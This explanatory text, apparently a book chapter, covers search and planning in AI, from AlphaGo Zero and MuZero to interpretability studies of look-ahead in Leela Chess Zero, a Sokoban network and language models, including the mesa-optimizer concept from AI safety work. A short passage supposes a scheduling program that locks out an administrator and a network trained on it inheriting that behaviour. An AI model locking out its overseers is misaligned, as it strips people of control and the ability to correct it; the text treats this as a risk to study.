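The first term matters because a search guided by a bad network can be wrong, and training only on the search's choices could reinforce the error. The rules determine who won a finished game, regardless of what the network predicted.

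A loop like this can also get stuck if the network gives a good move so little probability that the search never tries it. Silver and colleagues therefore gave random noise a 25 per cent weight in the priors for the first move of each search. They also let a new network generate training games only after it had won more than 55 per cent of 400 games against the best one so far. Anthony and colleagues found no need for such a test in Hex.

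After three days of training and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. For comparison, DeepMind trained the same kind of network on human games, and it was better at predicting human moves but much worse at winning. Ladders, which are forced sequences of captures that may run across the whole board, are among the first things human beginners learn, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in training.

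DeepMind then extended the method to chess and the Japanese game shogi with AlphaZero. In its first published chess match, AlphaZero won 28 games against Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none. The blog post *truth from zero* (2017) describes this result as less impressive than AlphaZero's achievements in Go and shogi.

### The search as a cautious maximiser

Monte Carlo tree search moves probability towards the best move without giving it everything. Grill and colleagues worked out what it is approximating in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020). They showed that the visit counts come close to the policy y that maximises

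Σ q y − λ × KL(P, y)

The first part is the average value of a move chosen from y, where q is the value the search has found for each move. The second part is a penalty for departing from the network's priors. KL(P, y), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum of P × ln(P/y) over all the moves. It is zero if y equals P, and grows without limit as y approaches zero for any move that has a nonzero prior. "Regularised" means that the maximisation includes this kind of penalty.

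The weight λ is c√N/(m + N), where m is the number of legal moves. In the example it is 10/103, or about 0.097, and the exact solution gives 20.1 per cent to A, 69.3 per cent to B and 10.7 per cent to C. The search gave them 20, 70 and 10 per cent. The two agree closely because at each step the selection rule adds a visit to the move whose share is, by the measure above, most valuable to increase. Visit counts are whole numbers, so they can only approximate the solution.

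With no penalty, B would get 100 per cent. The penalty weakens as the search continues, so more search brings the program closer to a pure maximiser. After 10,000 simulations with the same values, B would get about 96 per cent.

The approximation is poor with very few simulations. Five simulations can only divide the visits into fifths, and a good move found on the last simulation gets only one visit. Grill and colleagues replaced the visit counts with the exact solution and tested both versions on the video game Ms. Pac-Man. With five simulations per move, the version with the exact solution learned faster and scored higher. With about 24 or more, the two performed similarly.

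The penalty resembles a quantilizer's trusted distribution, since both methods favour high-scoring actions while staying near a starting point. But a quantilizer's starting point is fixed, while in expert iteration the improved policy becomes the prior for the next search, so small steps can add up to an enormous change. AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and went on to beat every earlier Go program.

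### MuZero and the cost of a learned model

AlphaZero needs the rules of the game to work out the position that each move in its search would lead to. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, which learns a substitute for the rules. One part of its network turns the program's input into a list of numbers, a second predicts how an action would change those numbers, and a third uses them to predict the value of the situation and the best next action. The search runs on these lists instead of real board positions.

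MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi, slightly exceeded it in Go, and set a new record across 57 Atari video games. It partly answers Brooks's complaint that researchers do the hard work by deciding which facts matter, because training decides what the lists contain. But the network is trained only to predict rewards, values and the search's choices, so nothing in training makes it track a fact that affects none of them. If breaking the vase lost no points, MuZero's training could leave the vase out, just as a person left it out of the robot's planner.

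Errors in a learned model can also lead a search to bad actions. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) removed the network's priors, so that the search treated all actions as equally promising. With a perfect model, extra simulations largely made up for the missing priors. With MuZero's own model, the search did much worse in a pole-balancing task and failed completely in a lunar landing task and in the Atari game Breakout. The priors seem to keep the search away from actions whose results the model predicts badly. Without them, the search is more likely to find those actions and rely on the wrong predictions.

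Planning helped MuZero most while it was learning. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) tested versions with different amounts of search on eight tasks, scoring an untrained network as 0 and full MuZero as 100. A version that looked only one step ahead to compute its training targets, and acted without search, had a median score of 46.7. Using a deeper search for those targets raised the median to 68.5. Using search only to choose actions during training instead raised it to 66.7, because better play led the program into more useful situations. They found that shallow search was often enough, with two-step search doing surprisingly well even in Go on a small board, and that planning alone did not produce strong generalisation to unfamiliar situations.

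The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces later work on offline learning, unpredictable environments and complicated action spaces to MuZero.

### How much strength survives without the search

Several groups have measured how well these networks play when nobody lets them search:

| Program | Game | Network alone | With search | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Go | 3,055 | 5,185 | 2,130 |
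| AlphaZero | Chess | 1,777 | 2,470 | 693 |
| Leela Chess Zero | Chess | 2,292 | 2,858 | 566 |

The Go ratings come from Silver and colleagues, who allowed five seconds of search per move, and the chess ratings from Ruoss and colleagues, who allowed 400 simulations. The two scales are not comparable, so only the differences within each game mean much. In all three cases the network plays its most probable move.

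Without search, AlphaGo Zero's network was nearly as strong as the first published AlphaGo, which had a rating of 3,144 and had beaten the European champion using a search that ran on 176 graphics processors. So distillation kept much of what earlier searches had found, but running a new search still added more than 2,000 points to the network's rating.

How much MuZero gained from search depended on the task. In Go, its rating rose by more than 1,000 points as its thinking time increased from a tenth of a second to 50 seconds per move (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, *MuZero*, 2020). In Atari games, more search helped only slightly, and not beyond about 100 simulations. The network did well there even without look-ahead, and MuZero's developers suggested that it had learned to "internalise the benefits of search".

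*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much additional training can replace search. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on Hex boards of different sizes, then varied how much each one searched during play. On the largest board, each tenfold increase in training computation let him cut the computation used in play by a factor of about 15 without losing strength. No further reduction is possible once the search has shrunk to a single evaluation by the network.

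Training is done once, while search uses compute at every move, so a heavily used system has good reason to train more and search less. Jones had expected that gaining strength through search during play would take much less compute than gaining it through training. He explained the result by noting that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them. His exchange rate between training and search may not hold in other games. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites similar gains from training in Connect Four and Pentago, but those gains don't show how much search the extra training can replace.

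### Searchless chess

Ruoss and colleagues trained a chess network on Stockfish's searches in a single round, without the step that improves the teacher. They thought the method unlikely to produce a player much better than its source. In their tournament, the network rated 2299, compared with 2711 for the version of Stockfish that supplied its training data. It played at grandmaster level against people online, but against other programs on the same website it again rated 2299.

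Without search, the network can fail to finish a game it is winning. Several moves may all score close to 100 per cent, and the network has no record of its last plan, so it may start one winning sequence, switch to another on the next move, and end up with a draw. To prevent this, Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish, a search program, choose among the top five moves whenever all five scored above 99 per cent, so the "searchless" player had some help from search in games it had almost won.

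Better training has narrowed the gap on some tests. *Stop Regressing* (2024) reports that encoding Stockfish's scores differently let a network of the same size match AlphaZero using 400 simulations on chess puzzles. Recognition can even help where search has difficulty. The network in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) recognised a fortress, a position that the weaker side can hold indefinitely, and found the only move that drew. A search can struggle to establish that a fortress will hold because the attacker always has another move to try.

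The leading chess engines search when they play. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists their April 2026 ratings as 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela. A network that plays well without an external search may have learned to look ahead to some extent within its own computation.

### A comparison with chunking

Like expert iteration, Soar's chunking turns the results of search into quick responses. Both methods can preserve mistakes, because using the learned rule or network doesn't repeat the reasoning that led to the original choice.

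Chunking can learn from a single episode, while a network needs many thousands of examples and spreads its knowledge across parameters that people can't read as they can read Soar's rules. But a network takes the same time to answer however many games it has trained on, whereas each new rule gives Soar more conditions to check. A network can also respond sensibly to positions that don't exactly match any it has seen before.

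Expert iteration has another advantage in games. AlphaGo Zero learns from who won each game as well as from its own searches, so its evaluations of positions can improve along with its choice of moves.

### Theorem proving and language models

Theorem proving suits expert iteration because a program can check every proof exactly. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which the company described in *Nature* in November 2025, uses a network to suggest steps in Lean and a tree search to combine them. It then trains on the results, with Lean checking which proofs are valid. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest, but it took days, while the contestants had nine hours.

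Mathematics has no opponent to keep the problems at the right difficulty. If every problem is too hard, the search finds no proofs and the network has nothing new to learn from, while easy problems teach it little. Before each round, BFS-Prover, a ByteDance system from 2025, removes the problems that a simple search can already solve. It also replaces Monte Carlo tree search with best-first search, which extends the partial proof to whose steps the language model assigns the highest probability, adjusted for length. It proved about 73 per cent of the problems in a standard test set, so expert iteration does not depend on one search algorithm.

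In the simplest version for ordinary language models, the model writes many complete solutions instead of searching a tree. A checker keeps the solutions with the right answer, and the model is then trained on them. If a model solves a problem only 5 per cent of the time, 60 independent attempts have a 95 per cent chance of including a correct one. This is generate and test, with training used to improve the generator. Checking only the answer is a weaker test than checking a proof in Lean, because it can accept a solution in which two mistakes cancel out. Training will then make both mistakes more likely.

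Searching within a solution has proved harder. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in January 2025 that it had tried Monte Carlo tree search while developing its reasoning model R1 but could not make the model improve through repeated search. A chess position offers about 35 moves, but a language model chooses from more than 100,000 fragments of text at each step, so two steps allow about 1,200 sequences in chess and over ten billion in text. DeepSeek limited how far the search could expand each point in the tree, but the search then tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. DeepSeek also had trouble training a network to judge unfinished reasoning, and tree search relies on these judgments to select what to explore next.

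DeepSeek tried AlphaZero's method on free text without success, and trained R1 by reinforcement learning on complete answers instead. Its report is good evidence that the method doesn't transfer easily to free text, but it includes no measurements of the failed attempt, and another design might have worked. AlphaProof succeeded with a tree search in Lean, which rejects invalid steps immediately.

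Language models can also learn from the results of another program's search. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) trained a model on 54.3 billion chess move evaluations, mostly produced by running Stockfish for one second on each position. Like Ruoss and colleagues' network, the model reproduced Stockfish's evaluations well but not perfectly.

### What a policy inherits from search

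With distillation, one system finds a choice and another makes it. In the example with three moves, the network originally preferred A, and the search needed 100 simulations to settle on B. After enough training, the network picks B immediately, without comparing it with other moves. Someone who inspected only the finished program would find no tree, simulations or list of alternatives, even though the search used all three to choose B.

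A network can also learn a harmful choice this way. Suppose engineers train a network on the decisions of the office scheduling program that locked out the administrator. The network could learn to lock out administrators whenever it has to produce a schedule, without predicting what they might do. Removing the search from the finished product would not remove this behaviour, so engineers would have to look for it in the training data or in what the network does.

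But a network that has only learned which action the search chose may handle surprises badly. If the administrator's account had a new name, a planner with an accurate model of the office could work out another way to lock it, while the network might try the old name and fail. Ruoss and colleagues' network had similar trouble in winning positions, where it could make one good move after another and still not finish the game.

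## Search inside game-playing networks

A network that plays chess without an external tree search could still be searching within its own layers. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it searches through a set of options, such as outputs or plans, for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. Gradient descent is an optimizer in this sense because it searches through possible parameters. If it produces a network that is also an optimizer, the paper calls that network a mesa-optimizer.

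The definition concerns how a system works, so behaviour alone cannot show whether something meets it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but the only search took place when a person designed the cap. A table that listed the best move for every chess position would play perfectly without comparing anything. To find out whether a network searches, researchers have to look inside it for three things:

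1. Candidates: the network represents two or more options, such as different sequences of moves.
2. Evaluation: it scores them by how well they would achieve an objective.
3. Choice: the scores determine which option it takes.

To pass the evaluation test, a program's score for an option has to depend on what choosing that option would lead to. An image classifier scores every label it knows and reports the highest, but Hubinger and colleagues do not generally count image classifiers as optimizers. The classifier's score for "cat" reflects how closely the picture resembles cats in the training data and does not depend on what would happen if the program said "cat". A chess policy network also gives every legal move a probability, but that probability may only reflect how often similar moves were right in training.

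### Selection and control

The AI safety researcher Abram Demski drew a related distinction in *Selection vs Control* (2019). A selection process can examine many candidates and discard unsuitable ones, as A* does with routes. A control process, such as a missile's guidance system, has only one attempt, so it has to act, observe the result and correct its course.

Hubinger and colleagues' definition covers selection, in which a system compares candidate options. A thermostat that keeps a room at 20 degrees shows outcome-directed behaviour, but it doesn't meet the definition because it never represents an alternative. Many systems combine selection and control. A chess program, for example, controls one real game by selecting among many simulated continuations.

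### Why training might produce a search

One argument for expecting networks to learn search is that a search procedure can be very compact. A program that solves any maze can be shorter than written directions through one long maze, which have to specify every turn. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that if training favours simple solutions strongly enough, it might produce a general maze-solver even when the training data contain only one maze.

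They also argue that search becomes more useful as situations become more varied, and illustrate this with a simple model. Suppose training can supply P bits of optimization power, in Yudkowsky's sense, and the network will face N situations that each need a completely different response. Training can spend its bits on ready-made responses, which it has to divide among the N situations. It can also spend f(x) bits on building a search that contributes x bits in every situation. The total for each situation is then

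(P − f(x))/N + x

Let P be 1,000 and let each bit of search ability cost 50 bits to build, so that training can afford at most 20:

| Number of situations | Bits per situation without search | Bits per situation with a 20-bit search |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 20 |
| 200 | 5 | 20 |

Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model makes questionable simplifications. The assumption that no response helps in more than one situation especially favours search. Ruoss and colleagues' chess network plays well in positions it has never seen, so much of what it learned from one position must apply to others.

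In 2022, John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, added that large problems break up into many smaller ones, so a search that accepts any goal as an input can be reused for all of them. STRIPS works this way. The same program plans for a new goal when it is given a different list of goal facts. Wentworth expected capable networks to learn something similar. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment: Just Retarget The Search*, he proposed finding where such a network stores its goal and replacing it with the goal that people want.

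There are also reasons to expect training to produce stored heuristics instead. A search repeats its work every time it runs, so if training penalises slow computation, Hubinger and colleagues expect it to favour heuristics. Many networks have a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps any internal search could take. Gradient descent works by small improvements, so it may never reach a search algorithm that is useless until most of its parts are in place.

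In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues thought that a network able to play chess well without a hand-written search would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. Networks that play well without a hand-written search now exist, and researchers have examined one of them closely.

### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies a policy network from Leela Chess Zero without its external search. The network has 109 million parameters in 15 layers, and learned to predict the moves that an earlier Leela network had found with tree search. It keeps a list of numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares, and every layer updates these lists. Components called attention heads carry information between squares. This layout makes the network unusually easy to study, because information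 about a move tends to be in the activations for the squares involved.

The researchers started with 900,000 chess puzzles, each with one winning line of at least three moves, counting both players' moves. They removed the puzzles that a weaker version of Leela could solve, since simple heuristics might be enough for those, and the ones the full network got wrong. About 22,500 remained. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, the square h4 should affect its calculations before the knight has moved.

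They tested this with activation patching:

1. Make a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, so that the winning move no longer works.
2. Run the network on both boards and save the activations.
3. Run it on the original board again, but replace the activations for one square in one layer with those from the changed board.
4. Measure how far the network's confidence in the winning move falls.

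A large fall means the replaced activations held information the network needed. Jenner and colleagues chose changes that greatly affected Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network's, which made any effect more likely to come from something deeper than a shallow heuristic.

The researchers measured confidence in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the network gives the winning move. Replacing the activations on the third move's destination in layer 10 lowered the log odds by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. For comparison, they took the most influential of 61 other squares in each puzzle, leaving out the changed square and the first move's destination. Replacing the activations there lowered the log odds by an average of 0.55, enough to reduce 50 per cent to 37 per cent.

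The researchers also found that an attention head labelled L12H12 often carries information from the third move's destination to the first move's destination, where the network uses it to choose a move. This connection is one of about 1.5 million attention weights. Setting it to zero lowered the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of the puzzles, a much larger effect than setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero.

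Other heads connect squares that a particular piece could travel between, such as "rook heads" for rooks. When the third move was a rook move, the researchers stopped the rook heads from carrying information out of the rook's destination square, which should hide what the rook would attack from there. They did the same for knights and bishops. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking information from a random square, had little effect.

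Finally, they used a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a particular fact from a network's activations. It identified the third move's destination with 92 per cent accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15 per cent on a copy of the network with random parameters, so the accuracy came mostly from what the trained network had computed. A probe shows only that a fact is available in the activations, not that the network uses it, but the patching results provide evidence that Leela does use this one.

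These experiments show that the network represents a future move and that the move's consequences affect its choice, but each experiment followed a single line of play, so they do not show that the network passes the candidates test. A chess master who recognises a familiar mating pattern may recall all three moves together and play the first without considering alternatives. Jenner and colleagues say they did not test whether Leela compares different lines. They also chose puzzles that favour look-ahead, and found weaker effects when the opponent's reply did not land on the same square as the first move.

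### Do two lines compete?

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested whether Leela compares alternative lines of play. He collected 609 puzzles with two good first moves, one starting line A and the other line B, each of which Leela chose about half the time. Patching the network's activations at the destination square of B's third move often made Leela more likely to choose A's first move, and the same happened with the lines reversed.

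Part of this effect is automatic. The probabilities of all the moves must add up to 100 per cent, so anything that weakens one of two leading moves strengthens the other. The effect still counts as evidence because the weakening came from a square that line B would reach only two moves later. Leela therefore appears to represent two future lines at once, and the later moves in each affect which one it starts. That passes the candidates test and partly passes the other two. However, nobody has found a part of the network that stores a score for each line, and the effects were smaller than in puzzles with one winning line.

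In longer puzzles, Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves. His probes were much less accurate for the seventh move, though they still did better than probes of a random network. Cruz could also decode the opponent's replies from the activations, but patching the squares of those replies showed no significant direct effect unless the player also moved there. A conventional chess search depends heavily on the opponent's best reply, so Leela's procedure may be quite different. Cruz concluded that he could not tell real planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

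### When the network drops the right answer

Leela may play a different move even when look-ahead finds the winning one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined the same network with the logit lens. This technique passes the activations from each layer directly to the network's output stage, to show which move it would choose if the remaining layers added nothing. In many puzzles, the winning move ranked first in a middle layer but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues called these "forgotten puzzles" and collected 8,648 of them using nearly the same selection rules as Jenner and colleagues.

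The researchers repeated the earlier experiments to test whether look-ahead had failed in these positions. The third move's destination was again unusually important. Probes found it with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in puzzles that the network solved. In 61.6 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, removing the single connection in L12H12 had a larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095.

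Something else must therefore outweigh the look-ahead. Of the forgotten puzzles, 87.3 per cent involve a sacrifice, and in 68.3 per cent the network replaces the winning move with a quiet one, which neither captures a piece nor gives check. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe play. To test this, they adjusted the activations in a late layer so that the network put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. Random adjustments of the same kind had far less effect.

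This is good evidence that caution contributes to the failures, but it doesn't prove that the adjustment only uncovered answers the network had already found. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same adjustment solved 519 extra puzzles and lost 129 that the network had solved before. It also solved 34.4 per cent of the puzzles in that set that no layer had previously solved. Puzzles reward aggressive moves more often than ordinary games do, so a bolder player will solve more of them for other reasons too.

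The network's preference for safety works in most games and seems to have carried over to positions where it loses. The preference did not come from a mistake in what the network was trained to predict. When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, the search gave the winning move 93.1 per cent of its visits on average. Training on those positions would have taught the network to play the right move, but such positions had probably never come up.

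Leela has a second output, which estimates who will win. In 97 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, this estimate was better after the winning move than after the move the network ranked highest, so a program that tried both moves and compared the estimates would nearly always have chosen correctly. The network fails the choice test on these puzzles because neither its representation of the winning line nor its higher estimate for the better position determines which move it plays.

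### A network that learned Sokoban without a search to copy

Leela learned from the results of tree search, so it may have acquired its look-ahead by imitating a program that looked ahead. Work on the puzzle game Sokoban removes this complication. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid and cannot pull them, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve. Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, like the STRIPS planning problems that Bylander studied.

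Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An investigation of model-free planning*, tested whether a network would learn to plan without a built-in planning procedure. Its layers had memory and ran several times before each move. Training was "model-free", meaning the network learned from rewards alone, with no supplied model of the game and no search to copy. It still played about as well as systems designed to plan.

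Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a network of the same design and found that six extra steps of computation before its first move raised its success rate by 4.7 per cent. More than 16 steps made the result slightly worse. The gain was largest on levels with long solutions. In some levels where placing the first box can block the others, the network pushed that box onto a target about four steps too early, but avoided this mistake when given the extra steps.

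The network learned on its own to gain time by sometimes walking in a circle before making a move it could not undo. Its plan changed 60 per cent faster during these circles than at other times.

Search would explain why extra time helped the network, but there are other possible explanations, such as information needing several rounds of computation to spread across the board. The benefit was also unrelated to the number of nodes that A* would expand on the same level, so if the network was searching, it was not searching the way A* does.

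### Reading and changing the network's plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the network's plan in its activations. They trained one probe to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and another to predict the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Either probe could also predict "never". Each had only 160 parameters and received only the activations for the square in question. These probes were far more accurate than similar ones given the board instead of the activations.

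The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and several could grow at once. In some levels a shorter route appeared first, and a longer one replaced it when the first turned out to be blocked. The predictions became more accurate when the network had more time.

To test whether the network follows this plan, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the pattern that the probe associated with "never" to the squares on the short route, and the pattern for the right direction to the start of the long route. The intervention counted as a success if the network solved the level by the long route. The controls used random patterns of similar size:

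| Layer | Player takes the long route | With random patterns | Box takes the long route | With random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results from the random patterns varied widely between trials, but the trained probes did much better in every column. The network therefore represents a plan and acts on it. The evidence that it evaluates plans is weaker, since it comes mainly from individual levels in which the plan improved.

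Taufeeque and colleagues were more cautious in their 2024 paper. Their probe predicted how boxes would move up to 50 steps ahead with over 90 per cent accuracy, and changing the activations it read often changed the moves. When they stopped interfering, the network usually abandoned the bad plan they had imposed and formed a better one. But they found no sign that the network held two plans at once, and no stored value for comparing plans. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and pick the best.

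### How plans grow and die

A second study by much of the same team found the competing plans that the first had missed. In Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, the researchers read the network's activations without probes. The network keeps many separate maps of the board, called channels, and some of them mark the squares from which a box will move in one particular direction. By examining the connections between channels, they worked out how the network builds a plan:

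1. It marks a few squares next to each box and each target.
2. It extends these marks into paths, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. The connections that continue in a straight line are stronger than those that turn, so a path tends to turn only when it can't continue.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which stop the path.
4. The same connections carry the negative values back along the path, erasing it step by step so that another path can take over.
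5. Where two paths would push a box in different directions from the same square, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one survives.

In one test level, a box could reach its target equally well by going down and then right, or right and then down. Both paths appeared at first with nearly equal strength, but within two steps the slightly stronger one had eliminated the other. When the researchers cut the connections through which the two directions suppress each other, both paths remained.

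To check that these channels matter in real play, the researchers repeatedly erased the network's memory in them. Erasing the 59 channels that store paths cut the success rate by 57.6 per cent, while erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5 per cent. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut it by 41.3 per cent, so the difference is not just due to the number of channels erased. The main mechanisms also appeared in four other separately trained networks.

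The Sokoban network clearly passes the candidates test, since it held two routes to the same target at once. It also passes the choice test, because cutting the connections between the routes stopped it from settling on one. Evaluation is harder to judge. Targets strengthen a path and obstacles weaken it, so its strength works somewhat like a score. But the strength does not reflect the path's length, even though training deducted 0.1 points for each step. The network usually takes the shorter path because that path connects a box to a target sooner. The researchers used this to make the network take the longer of two paths.

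Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer. That seems right for the objective of getting boxes to targets, which the activations represent, but not for the objective of using few steps, which exists only in the timing. The procedure is also closer to satisficing than to maximising, because the network tends to choose the first route to connect and doesn't compare lengths.

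### Searching for a different goal

Wentworth's argument requires a search that can accept a new goal, and a search that works for one game may not. The Sokoban network copes well with new layouts. Bush and colleagues saw it form plans on boards with extra boxes and targets, and on boards where walls appeared or disappeared during play. After Taufeeque and colleagues made the connections that extend paths 1.4 times as strong, the network solved a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards.

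In all these cases the aim was to push boxes onto targets. A person who understands Sokoban could, if asked, immediately try to line the boxes up against a wall instead, and STRIPS could do the same if someone rewrote its goal. The network has no input for such a request. Its representation of how boxes move is at least partly separate from its detection of targets, so researchers might be able to redirect it by marking an ordinary square as a target inside the network. That would change where the boxes go, but would not give the network a different kind of goal.

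Leela's goal is just as fixed. In one variant of chess, players try to lose all their pieces, which move in much the same way as in ordinary chess. A search that could be given new goals could play this variant using what Leela has learned about those moves, but none of the experiments on Leela shows that its look-ahead can do this.

Wentworth's proposal also works only if the goal is stored somewhere that controls what the network does. In the Sokoban network, the preference for short routes comes from how quickly paths grow, so there is no stored preference to rewrite. In Leela, even if researchers redirected the look-ahead, the last layers could still replace its answer with a safer move.

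## Language models and planning

A language model could search while it computes a single token (a word or part of a word), in the reasoning it writes before an answer, or with the help of a program that calls it many times and discards most of its proposals. People write the search procedure when such a program is used, but in the other two cases researchers have to find out whether the model has learned a search procedure.

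### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, and his colleagues argued in 2024 that a language model cannot do principled reasoning on its own, because it spends the same amount of computation on every token. The argument is persuasive for hard planning problems, which can require enormous amounts of search. But *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) points out that people plan ahead when they speak even though their planning abilities are also limited, and that writing a rhyme takes only modest planning.

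The best-known evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In 2025 its researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had split the network's activations into features, which are patterns that each tend to represent one concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

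When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the planned word had also shaped the words before it. When they inserted a feature for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, the line ended with that word 70 per cent of the time.

This result partly meets the three tests for internal search. The network represented two candidates, and changing their strength changed which word it produced. But nobody showed that it computed what each word would lead to and compared the results. It may have retrieved two words that rhyme with "grab it" and followed the stronger association. The researchers also found planned words in only about half the poems they examined, though their tools may have missed some.

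### How common planned words are

A probe can sometimes read a later word from a network's activations even if the network isn't planning. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) give the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict the next few numbers, but the model would not be working towards any of them. They therefore look for two effects. In forward planning, a representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write a suitable lead-up to it.

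A simple test of planning in language models is the choice between "a" and "an". After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model needs "an" only because the next word is "accountant". Among five Qwen-3 models, the two smallest always wrote "a". Only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, wrote "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that required it. Removing the features for the planned word made correct answers less common. Strengthening those features fivefold corrected many failures, even in models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. In a similar task, models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could compute that one dog was left and still write "there are 1 dog".

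Plans for a whole line were much rarer. The 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60 per cent of couplets with a correct rhyme. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme sound in its activations, it produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, which is forward planning. But the rest of the line had not adapted, since the model was about as likely to reach the new rhyme from its original line as from the line it wrote after the change.

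Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and called this kind of planning universal. They took a model's average activations for first lines ending in one sound, subtracted the average for another sound, and added the difference at a single token near the end of the first line. With this change, Google's Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" instead of "Soaring above where true joy will sing". They also took second lines that the models had written normally, removed the first line and the final word, and had the models complete the rest. Every model produced the original rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the line made that rhyme more likely.

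These results conflict less than they seem to. Maar and colleagues only needed to find a rate above chance. Hanna and Ameisen kept pushing the model towards the new rhyme while they compared the two lines, and this could have hidden a small contribution from the earlier words. A model may also start describing a moonlit scene because the rhyme is "-ight", without having settled on "night" or "light".

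A model may not use a plan that can be read from its activations. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found that a probe could read the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest models from three families. When they replaced the activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme, Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme in up to 63 per cent of its completions. The replacement had almost no effect on any other model, including one with 70 billion parameters. Those models kept taking the rhyme from the last word of the first line.

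In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model. The model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but features for "habit" had no effect until the last word, so it had improvised. It did plan in some programming tasks. In one, it used the formula n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6, and a feature for the final "2" was active before it wrote the first bracket. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model wrote a different function, which failed the tests. The model sometimes switched between planning and improvising within a single program.

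There is less evidence of plans for whole paragraphs. In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3.2 3B's activations at a paragraph break to predict the next paragraph. The predictions were about as close to the real paragraph as a continuation generated from that paragraph's first five tokens. Gemma 2 9B held little information about the next topic before the break. A model may therefore represent the next paragraph's topic without having planned its content.

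### Search in written reasoning

A model that writes out its reasoning is not limited to one pass through its layers. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next, so the text can store intermediate states. Suppose a model has to make 24 from 2, 3, 6 and 9, using each number once. Its reasoning might look like this:

| What the model writes | Role in the search |
|---|---|
| Try 9 × 2 = 18, which leaves 3 and 6. | Proposes a first step |
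| 18 + 6 = 24, but I haven't used the 3. | Checks a candidate and rejects it |
| 18 + 6 + 3 = 27, which is too high. | Checks another |
| Go back. Try 9 + 3 = 12, which leaves 2 and 6. | Backtracks and proposes a different step |
| 6 × 2 = 12, and 12 + 12 = 24. | Finds a candidate that passes, and stops |

This is generate and test without the safeguards of A*. No separate program keeps a list of unexplored states or checks the arithmetic, so the model can repeat a rejected branch or drop a good one. Here it drops 9 × 2 after two attempts. That is correct, because no combination of 18, 3 and 6 makes 24, but the text does not show this.

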